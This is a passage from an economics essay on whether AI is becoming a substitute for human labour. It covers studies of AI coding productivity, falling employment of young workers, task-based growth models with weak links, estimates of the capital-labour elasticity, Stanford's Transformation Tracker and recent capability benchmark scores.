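Chatterji and colleagues also describe a model that separates autonomous AI, which can complete projects alone, from AI that can only help people solve problems. In the model, autonomous AI raises total output more and favours the most knowledgeable workers, while AI that only assists benefits less knowledgeable workers. Evidence that firms have been slow to benefit from AI assistants is therefore weak evidence about how quickly they would benefit from autonomous agents.

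The reply is most convincing for jobs that already consist of messages and documents, and less so when the agent's work goes to a person who has no more time than before. If an agent drafts ten times as many contracts, the lawyer who approves them limits how many the firm can complete, and the firm has to change her job too. Chatterji and colleagues themselves expect larger gains from AI at the end of a production process, where fewer people have to handle its output.

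The normal-technology argument is also weakest in an important setting, the AI company. An agent that does AI research there needs no licence, robot body or outside customers. It might still have to wait for computing time or for experiments to finish, but it would avoid most of the obstacles that slow the spread of AI through hospitals and factories.

### What happened to output in software

Companies have little reason to run Cotra's test of firing their technical staff to see how much progress slows, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Much of it comes from software, where firms have gone furthest in using AI.

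Adoption figures alone are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that close to 50 percent of American workers now use AI, but a worker counts as a user whether AI corrects her spelling or does most of her job. Surveys of firms, such as the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, have the same weakness if they record only whether a firm uses AI, because a firm with one chatbot subscription and a firm that has automated its accounts department both answer yes.

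Even the share of work that AI does can be a poor guide to its effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine over 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions (short pieces of code) in the United States, but this had raised quarterly output by only an estimated 3.6 percent. Experienced programmers received nearly all the gains, which suggests that the tools of the time still required a skilled user.

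He and colleagues studied more recent tools at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month within a year. A pull request is a package of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The company gave engineers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

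He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to adopt, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted put the average effect at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as developers use AI more.

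By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI. Its coding would count as almost fully automated under a definition based on the share of tasks that AI performs. Yet total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, a larger increase than in pull requests per developer, which implies that about 50 percent more people were contributing code. The cost of AI doesn't explain why the company still employed developers. In April 2026, it spent $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or roughly $19 per pull request, which is far less than an engineer's pay. The evidence suggests that, in writing code, AI was assisting developers on a very large scale rather than replacing them.

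Signs of substitution are clearer in code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded mostly by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes later, although this measure would miss many kinds of defect. The shift to automated review supports part of the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, since a shortage of human reviewers led the company to automate review within months. However, the company took ten months to come close to its target under very favourable conditions. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12 percent and not statistically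 significant.

The gains look smaller when researchers measure finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. The first completed lines as people typed, the next wrote and edited code while the developer watched, and the latest worked on a task independently. The study matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The effects of using all three generations together were:

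| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adoption (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human effort needed at each later stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. Suppose that code and human effort are initially equally important to producing a finished change, and that human effort stays fixed. Doubling the amount of code then yields 21 percent more finished changes, and even an unlimited amount yields only 26 percent more.

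At 0.25, AI's output and human work are strong complements, so the result is evidence of assistance. But this elasticity applies to successive stages of software production, whereas the one in the substitution definition applies to capital and labour across the economy. It could also become outdated quickly. In the model, human effort stops limiting a stage once AI can do that stage without human review, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already moving in that direction. (Weak links of this kind may also limit the economy as a whole.)

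Human bottlenecks may not be the only limit. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software and found that the number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. In either case, replacing the remaining developers would produce more software, but not necessarily much more of value.

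### Fewer jobs for young workers

Payroll records measure employment more directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, for a fixed group of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of this age group in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

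Several details suggest that AI is replacing some of these young workers. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where, according to usage records for Anthropic's Claude, people use AI to carry out tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Firms also reduced employment mostly by hiring fewer young people, as one would expect if AI took over the simple, easily checked tasks that firms used to give beginners.

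Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and do not prove that AI caused the gap. Some differences between the groups of occupations began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, though the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

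Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that the jobs exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Rankings of jobs by these two traits have a correlation of 0.77. Beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely, so firms may prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered each factor separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of hires who were junior. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

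Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and they used Lambert and Schindler's data for some of their checks. Their study follows the number of young Americans employed up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's follows the junior share of hiring in four countries up to 2025. AI could therefore have become more important since Lambert and Schindler's data ended, and they do not rule out large effects on the labour market. But AI can hardly have started the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

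The newsletter suggests that both explanations could be right. Remote work may have split junior office jobs into routine tasks that people could assign and return electronically, which made those tasks easier to hand to AI. If so, some of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down had already happened for other reasons.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be replacing only one kind of labour. Total employment at the firms in the ADP data rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. AI can substitute for beginners while complementing experienced workers, which a single elasticity for all labour would hide. The balance could change, because experienced workers start out as beginners. If firms keep hiring fewer of them, people able to check an AI's work will become scarcer and more expensive, and firms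 will have more reason to automate the checking too.

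## Whether the economy has a tipping point

*The Economics of p(doom)* treats the arrival of TAI as a threshold. Machines and people complement each other while some essential task still needs a person, and they become substitutes once machines can do every essential task in production and research. Other economists describe production in much the same way but expect a long, gradual change in which machines take over most of the work while growth hardly speeds up. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of this disagreement to weak links, which are essential tasks that limit output while they improve slowly. Economists see weak links as a serious constraint on growth, whereas AI researchers and chief executives expect AI to have large effects within decades or even years.

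### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

A production function with a single fixed σ cannot show how capital and labour would turn from complements into substitutes. Economists who study automation therefore divide production into tasks. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Machines doing one task and people doing another are complements. A delivery company can replace its parcel sorters with robots, but if the robots sort ten times as many parcels and the company has the same number of drivers, it will deliver hardly any more.

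To put numbers on this, suppose that production consists of many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. The standard formula then reduces to

Y = 1 / (the average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the output of each task. Low values of y dominate this average. If half the tasks have an output of 1 and the other half have unlimited output, the average of 1/y is 0.5 and total output is only 2.

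At first people do everything, and y and Y both equal 1. Machines then take over a fraction β of the tasks. The workers move to the tasks that are left, each of which now receives 1/(1 − β) times as much labour as before. If the machines' output is unlimited, their tasks add nothing to the average. The human tasks make up a fraction 1 − β of the total, and 1/y is 1 − β in each of them, so the average is (1 − β)² and

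highest possible output = 1/(1 − β)²

Output can therefore rise to at most 4 times its original level when machines do 50 percent of tasks, 100 times at 90 percent and 10,000 times at 99 percent. If the displaced workers stopped working instead of moving to the remaining tasks, the limits would be 2, 10 and 100 times. A lower elasticity of substitution between tasks also lowers the limit. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output to at most 27 times its original level.

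The limit disappears only when β reaches 100 percent. In this sense, the model has a tipping point at full automation, and the last percentage point of automation matters more than all the others.

### When labour loses its share

Real machines have limited output. Let k be the machine output in each automated task, relative to that task's output at the start. Then

Y = 1 / ((1 − β)² + β/k)

The same two terms determine how people and machines divide the income. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price of a task falls proportionally more than its quantity rises, so each task earns in proportion to 1/y. The human tasks contribute (1 − β)² to the total and the machines' tasks contribute β/k, which gives

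labour share = (1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + β/k)

This holds as long as k is at least 1/(1 − β). If the machines are less productive than that, so many workers move into the human tasks that some can earn more by returning to the automated ones.

| Tasks automated | Labour share if k = 10 | Labour share if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 92% |
| 97% | about 9% | 48% |
| 99% | about 9% | 9% |

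The last two figures for k = 10 fall outside the formula's range. In these two cases, some people compete directly with machines, and the labour share stays at about 9 percent.

Labour keeps its share of income for longer when machines are more productive, because plentiful machine work becomes cheap and income goes to whatever is still scarce. With k at 1,000, machines that do 90 percent of the tasks earn only 8 percent of the income. The labour share falls to half at 73 percent automation if k is 10, but not until 97 percent if k is 1,000. The later fall is much steeper, with labour's share dropping from 92 percent to less than 10 percent as automation rises from 90 to 99 percent.

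How abrupt this would be depends on the pace of automation. If machines took over 2 percent of all tasks every year, going from 90 to 99 percent would take four and a half years. If they took over 2 percent of the tasks still left to people each year, the same change would take more than a century.

Wages give no warning either. With k at 1,000, the wage is 84 times its starting level when machines do 90 percent of tasks, and it peaks at about 260 times near 97 percent. By 99 percent it is back to 84 times, and under full automation it returns to its starting level, because a worker is then worth only what she can produce in competition with machines. The model is simple and assumes that anyone can move to any remaining task, but it shows that workers can be highly paid and essential to production shortly before full automation ends both conditions.

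### Past automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a richer version of the task model to American data. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, and let the productivity of people and machines differ from task to task and change over time. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. At the moment of the switch, the machine and the person cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterward because the machine improves much faster than people do.

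Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they examined. They also calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Machines could have become almost infinitely good at those tasks without making much difference, because the tasks people still did would have limited output.

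Their data also include a real case in which labour's share of income stayed high as automation spread. By their measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so people lost more than 70 percent of the tasks they once did. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Each newly automated task raised capital's share, but the falling cost of machine work lowered it almost as much.

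Computers followed the same pattern. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of income that American businesses pay for information technology fell from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if computing complements other inputs.

The weakest part of the study is how it counts automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved in private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The result also depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 57 percent of TFP growth instead of 87 percent. Markus'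 Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February seminar, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

The list also contains only tasks that people already did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat newer work, such as repairing computers, as a new way of doing an old task. This keeps the model manageable, but it means the model cannot show people moving into kinds of work that did not exist before.

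### Slow growth with weak links

Even extreme progress in one part of the economy has modest effects when the elasticity between tasks is low. In one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They assume that cognitive work currently earns a third of GDP, which is half of labour's share. GDP rises by only 18 percent, partly because the example holds everything else fixed, including the number of people doing physical work. If the displaced half of the workforce joined them and doubled the labour in every remaining human task, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. That is a large gain, but far below what people usually expect from AI that can do any job at a computer.

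The projections in the same paper add a feedback loop. More automation produces more ideas, and these improve the machines and lead to further automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds:

| | Machines improve as they did across private business | All machines improve as they did in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
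| Growth | Reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its earlier trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Income becomes infinite only in the equations, where growth accelerates without limit. In reality, something outside the model would stop this before income became infinite. Even so, the fast case describes a transformation within a working lifetime, and Jones and Tonetti expect the actual outcome to fall somewhere between the fast case and the slower one.

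For each speed, they also consider different outcomes for the last human tasks. If machines can never do about 3 percent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, capital's share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. If the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays near today's level. At the slower speed, the growth paths in these cases look the same for 75 years, so people living through those decades could not tell from growth figures whether a tipping point lay ahead.

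An earlier draft makes the same point by accident. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and slightly different assumptions about machines. The outcome depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ was 1.40 in the central case of the January draft, so growth exploded. It was 0.95 in the slower case of the March draft, so growth eventually settles at 0.95 × 1 / 0.05 = 19 percent a year. These values are on opposite sides of the tipping point, but forecast income in 2060 fell only from 19 percent above trend to 13 percent.

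### When no task needs a person

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once robots and computers can do everything that labour does, adding more of them remains useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent. If some important goods still needed human labour, labour's share might even rise. AI would then be like water in a desert. The owners of a few oases can charge a great deal, but if they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they earn less in total than before.

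The task model gives the same result. When machines do every task, a shortage in one task no longer matters to workers, because firms can build more machines for it, and doubling the machines doubles output. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes, even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 or lower. The substitution definition of TAI concerns the elasticity between capital and labour, so evidence that tasks will always complement each other does not show that TAI is impossible.

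Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, makes this argument against his forecasts. It describes a scenario with an elasticity of 0.2 in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent. The difference comes almost entirely from when general-purpose robots can match a typical worker, which Bayesian Investor expects around 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, and the low elasticity would no longer protect labour.

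The post is right that Jones and Tonetti's historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can hardly reflect recent AI. But its own forecast extends AI's rapid progress on computer tasks to physical work, and assumes that the remaining problems with robots are ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to need people for several decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The restriction to tasks that growth requires is important, because a company can build power stations and robot factories without running a kindergarten. Whoever owns the machines may be able to keep expanding without some of the tasks that are essential to how people want to live.

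The two sides therefore agree about most of the mathematics but disagree about the order in which the last human tasks will be automated. Over the past century, firms mostly automated tasks with specialised machines, so progress on one task did little to help automate others. If thousands of different tasks now need people because machines lack a single ability, such as reliable dexterity, then machines that gained it could take over many of those tasks at once. That would be a tipping point in practice, even if nothing in the model changed abruptly beforehand.

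Individual firms can have tipping points. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain. In this model, improvements in AI raise productivity unevenly. Suppose AI can do nine of the ten steps in processing a loan application, but a person has to do the fifth. The file changes hands twice, and someone has to understand it each time. Once AI can also do the fifth step, the firm saves the person's work on that step and both handovers. Across thousands of firms, these jumps in productivity would average out to smooth growth if they came at different times, and would change the economy abruptly only if the same improvement in AI triggered many of them together.

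AI may cause harm before it can do every task in the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can be enough to stop the whole chain. AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a farm.

### A high capital share that stops rising

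Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues against Trammell and Patel that labour's share might not fall to zero even if capital easily replaces labour, because an economy can stop growing even when the two are gross substitutes. Capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop. He thinks the economy would spend a long time in this middle range even if it eventually left that range.

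He adds that rapid progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so investors need a higher return to cover the loss. The loss is large. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. But at that rate, a dollar also buys about 37 percent more computing each year than it did the year before. By their estimate, the American stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, more than fortyfold, so obsolescence has not prevented very fast accumulation so far.

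### The difference between 0.95 and 1.05

The line at σ = 1 is sharp only in the long run. In the earlier example, an economy starts with a capital share of 40 percent and its capital stock grows tenfold. Capital's share falls to 37 percent if σ is 0.95 and rises to 43 percent if σ is 1.05. Output grows to 2.4 times its starting level in the first case and 2.6 times in the second. If capital grows 3 percent a year, the tenfold increase takes 78 years, so it would take that long for the two economies' capital shares to differ by six percentage points.

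As capital grows without limit, capital's share approaches zero in one of the same two economies and 100 percent in the other. But the change is very slow. If the capital stock grew by 10 percent a year while the number of workers stayed the same, capital's share would take more than 570 years to reach 90 percent at σ = 1.05, and about 55 years at σ = 2.

America's capital share moved by seven points between 1950 and 2023, for many reasons, and the effect of σ merely crossing 1 could not be distinguished from such changes. The tipping point would be visible only if σ jumped well past 1, as it does in the task model when machines take over the last human task.

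### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for decades without agreeing on it. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and found that the estimates differed mainly because of how each study modelled technical change.

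Suppose, for example, that capital per worker doubles and capital's share rises from 40 to 45 percent. An economist who assumes that technology did not favour either input will conclude that σ is about 1.4. Another, who believes that firms also automated some tasks, can explain the same rise with a σ below 1. The figures for capital and income fit both accounts, so the estimate of σ depends largely on what the economist assumes about technology.

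In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues gathered 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which they attribute to journals favoring some results over others, studies relying on differences between countries, and studies leaving out the equation that links the use of capital to its return. Correcting for these problems lowers the average to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti cite two more recent studies with somewhat higher results, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. Jones and Tonetti treat all these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because a firm that faces higher wages can also respond by automating more tasks.

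These estimates put σ below 1, and other evidence supports them. Trammell and Patel note that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour. If a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots were interchangeable, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as the same improvement in the workers, so inventors would have concentrated on the robots. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, but if capital could already have sustained growth by itself, better technology should have made growth accelerate.

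The underlying reason is that most machines have needed people to use them.

### Why past estimates say little about future machines

Past estimates are a poor guide to AI for the same reason. A study of lorries and drivers measures how readily firms change the mix of the two while each lorry needs a driver, so it contains no information about lorries that drive themselves. Farm records from 1850 would have shown that ploughs and horses were complements, since a plough needed a horse to pull it, but not that tractors would replace horses.

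*What Determines The Elasticity Of Substitution Between Capital And Labor?*, a review by Knoblach and Stoeckl, finds that the measured elasticity, σ, reflects many technological, non-technological and institutional influences, so it is not a fixed property of technology. A change in labour law, for example, could alter σ even if technology stayed the same. The elasticity also depends on substitution within each industry and on how easily spending moves between industries.

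Luduvice and Pinheiro partly avoid the problem by estimating an elasticity for AI itself. They treat AI hardware as a separate kind of capital and ask how readily it substitutes for a combination of highly skilled workers and their equipment. Their estimate is 0.89, so the two are complements, though only slightly. This offers little evidence that AI was already replacing skilled workers across the economy. But the data include only a few years in which AI played a substantial role, and AI's weight in their production function is only about 2.4 percent. The estimate applies to AI that skilled people used for parts of their work. An AI system that could do all of that work would be a different input, and economists could estimate its elasticity only after firms had begun to use it.

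## What each definition says about 2026

Without a current estimate of σ for AI, economists have to look for the effects that should follow if capital is becoming a substitute for labour. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed a list of these effects in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), where he asked whether progress in computing and AI would push the economy past a boundary after which growth keeps accelerating.

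### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

His model starts from growth accounting:

output growth = capital share × (growth of capital + rate at which capital improves) + labour share × growth of labour

If σ is above 1 and improved capital keeps growing faster than labour, capital's share approaches 100 percent and the labour term disappears. Suppose capital then improves by 10 percent a year and its stock also grows by 10 percent a year, so output grows by 20 percent. After seven years, each unit of capital yields about twice as much output, so the same saving rate makes the stock grow by 20 percent a year and output by 30 percent. After 14 years, output grows by 50 percent a year.

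Reaching that stage takes a long time. In Nordhaus's 2015 working paper of the same title, a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that improves by 10 percent a year runs for about 70 years before growth exceeds the chart's range. It takes this long because ρ is only 0.2 when σ is 1.25, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows about a fifth as fast as improved capital does. If improved capital grows by 13 percent a year, the ratio grows by about 2.4 percent a year, and capital's share of income takes 73 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. Growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent.

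The 2021 article looks for six signs:

- capital is a gross substitute for labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the ratio of capital to output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate
- information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital
- the official accounts are missing a rising amount of productivity growth

The 2015 version used a slightly different list, without σ. Only two of its tests were positive, the ones for capital's share and for information capital, and both quantities were rising slowly. Capital's share had risen about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but hoped the tests would serve as a "running scoreboard".

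### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched such a scoreboard in June as the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains that the tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's signs (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital) and drops the others. The lab plans to add unmeasured productivity later. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Nordhaus measured capital by the work it can do, and on that measure the ratio rises as machines take over. If one counts the machines themselves, the ratio eventually falls because each machine produces more.

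The lab also leaves out σ, the quantity in the substitution definition, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) explains some of the difficulty. In principle, economists can estimate σ from how income shares respond to prices. If AI becomes half as expensive relative to wages and σ is 1.5, the ratio of AI capital's income to labour's should rise by 41 percent. But firms have to reorganise before they can make full use of AI. If the ratio has risen by only 10 percent so far, an economist would infer a σ of 1.14 instead of 1.5.

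National accounts add to the problem. When an insurer pays for AI through a cloud subscription, statisticians usually record the purchase of a service, and the income appears as profit in the software industry. AI could therefore be replacing the insurer's clerks without any new capital appearing in the insurer's accounts. A few AI developers also account for most of the investment, so an estimate of σ might mainly describe those developers.

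In place of σ, the tracker has 12 indicators. The lab rates each one as follows:

1. It expresses the indicator so that an increase points towards transformation.
2. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how long departures from the line tend to last.
3. It generates many artificial histories with the same properties and fits a new line to each, which allows for error in the original estimate.
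4. From each history, it simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had merely fluctuated around its 2010 level.
5. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

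The ratings of 1 July 2026 were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity, in labour productivity and in energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
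| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even the two strong ratings are weaker than they sound, because of the 2010 baseline. Suppose a share was 40 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 points every year since, and that 95 percent of the simulations put it below 42 percent. Its 2026 value of 43.2 percent counts as strong evidence, even though the share is rising no faster than it did before ChatGPT. The lab chose this baseline so that a persistent trend would count. It describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, so they don't show that AI has changed the economy's course.

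Some positive ratings would also occur by chance. If 12 indicators only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, an average of 2.4 would be at or above the 80th percentile. Six is well above that, but the indicators overlap, and software contributes to at least two of them.

### Labour's share since ChatGPT

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, treats a decline in labour's share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. Labour's share in American private business outside farming fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022. Prakken finds no further decline between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. This doesn't contradict the tracker's strong rating for capital's share, because the lab compares today's level with the 2010 level.

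Prakken's result depends on removing taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose firms have $100 to divide and workers get $61. With $7 of these taxes on top, labour's share of the total is 57 percent. If new tariffs raise the taxes to $9, labour's share drops to 56 percent, although workers and owners divide the $100 as before. The official figures include these taxes, so a drop caused by the recent rise in customs duties could easily look like an effect of AI.

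Even the earlier decline in the American labour share may be partly an artefact of changes in accounting rules. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, cited research in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finding that the share has not fallen under consistent rules. As the task model illustrates, a steady share is not good evidence that AI has automated little.

Luduvice and Pinheiro, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that AI has so far slightly complemented skilled workers. In their model, halving the price of AI capital raises output by about 1 percent. If production instead comes to rely twice as heavily on AI while its price stays the same, output falls by 1.9 percent, because firms then need more AI, which is still scarce. Both effects are small compared with what any definition of TAI requires, though the model describes the AI that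 firms had bought by 2024.

### Capital's share along the supply chain

The tracker's most direct evidence on whether machines could multiply without people is the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the part of each dollar spent on a good that becomes income for capital. It counts every stage of the supply chain, because a factory without workers may still buy parts and machines that many people helped to make.

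Take a $1,000 server with a two-stage supply chain:

| | Wages | Income of capital | Purchases from the supplier | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $100 | $300 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Supplier of parts and replacement machines | $300 | $300 | None | $600 |

Within the server maker's own factory, capital receives $300 out of $400, or 75 percent. Along the whole chain it receives $600 out of $1,000:

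network-adjusted share = 0.30 + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.60

The 0.30 is the server maker's capital income per dollar of the price, the 0.60 in brackets is the part of the price that goes to the supplier, and the 0.50 is capital's share at the supplier. Suppose the server maker fully automates its factory, the price stays the same, and the owners keep the $100 they used to pay in wages. Capital's share within the factory rises to 100 percent, but the network-adjusted share rises only to 70 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if the supplier needed no workers either.

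At 100 percent, machines would be reproducing themselves. No one would earn wages for making the server, the machines that made it, or the machines that made those machines. Because the number of kinds of machine is limited, the chain would eventually lead back to machines that make more of their own kind, directly or through others. Owners could then expand that part of the economy without hiring anyone.

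This measure could detect machines building machines while people still provide consumer services, because the network-adjusted share for machinery would approach 100 percent. Trammell, who works on the tracker, told Patel that the figure for American computers and electronics has been stable at around 50 percent. In July 2026 the lab rated it flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any sector was also flat, and lower than earlier in the century.

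Trammell expects some goods to reach 100 percent eventually, but thinks this could move capital's share of the whole economy in either direction. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend most of their money on performers and carers. He thinks it more likely that they will keep finding new goods to spend it on. A Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that richer people would stop wanting more horses, yoghurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, but people found many other things to buy.

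### Results from capability tests

The economic measures have barely moved, but scores on capability tests have risen very quickly:

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best at release, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
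| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't measure them well. A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers.

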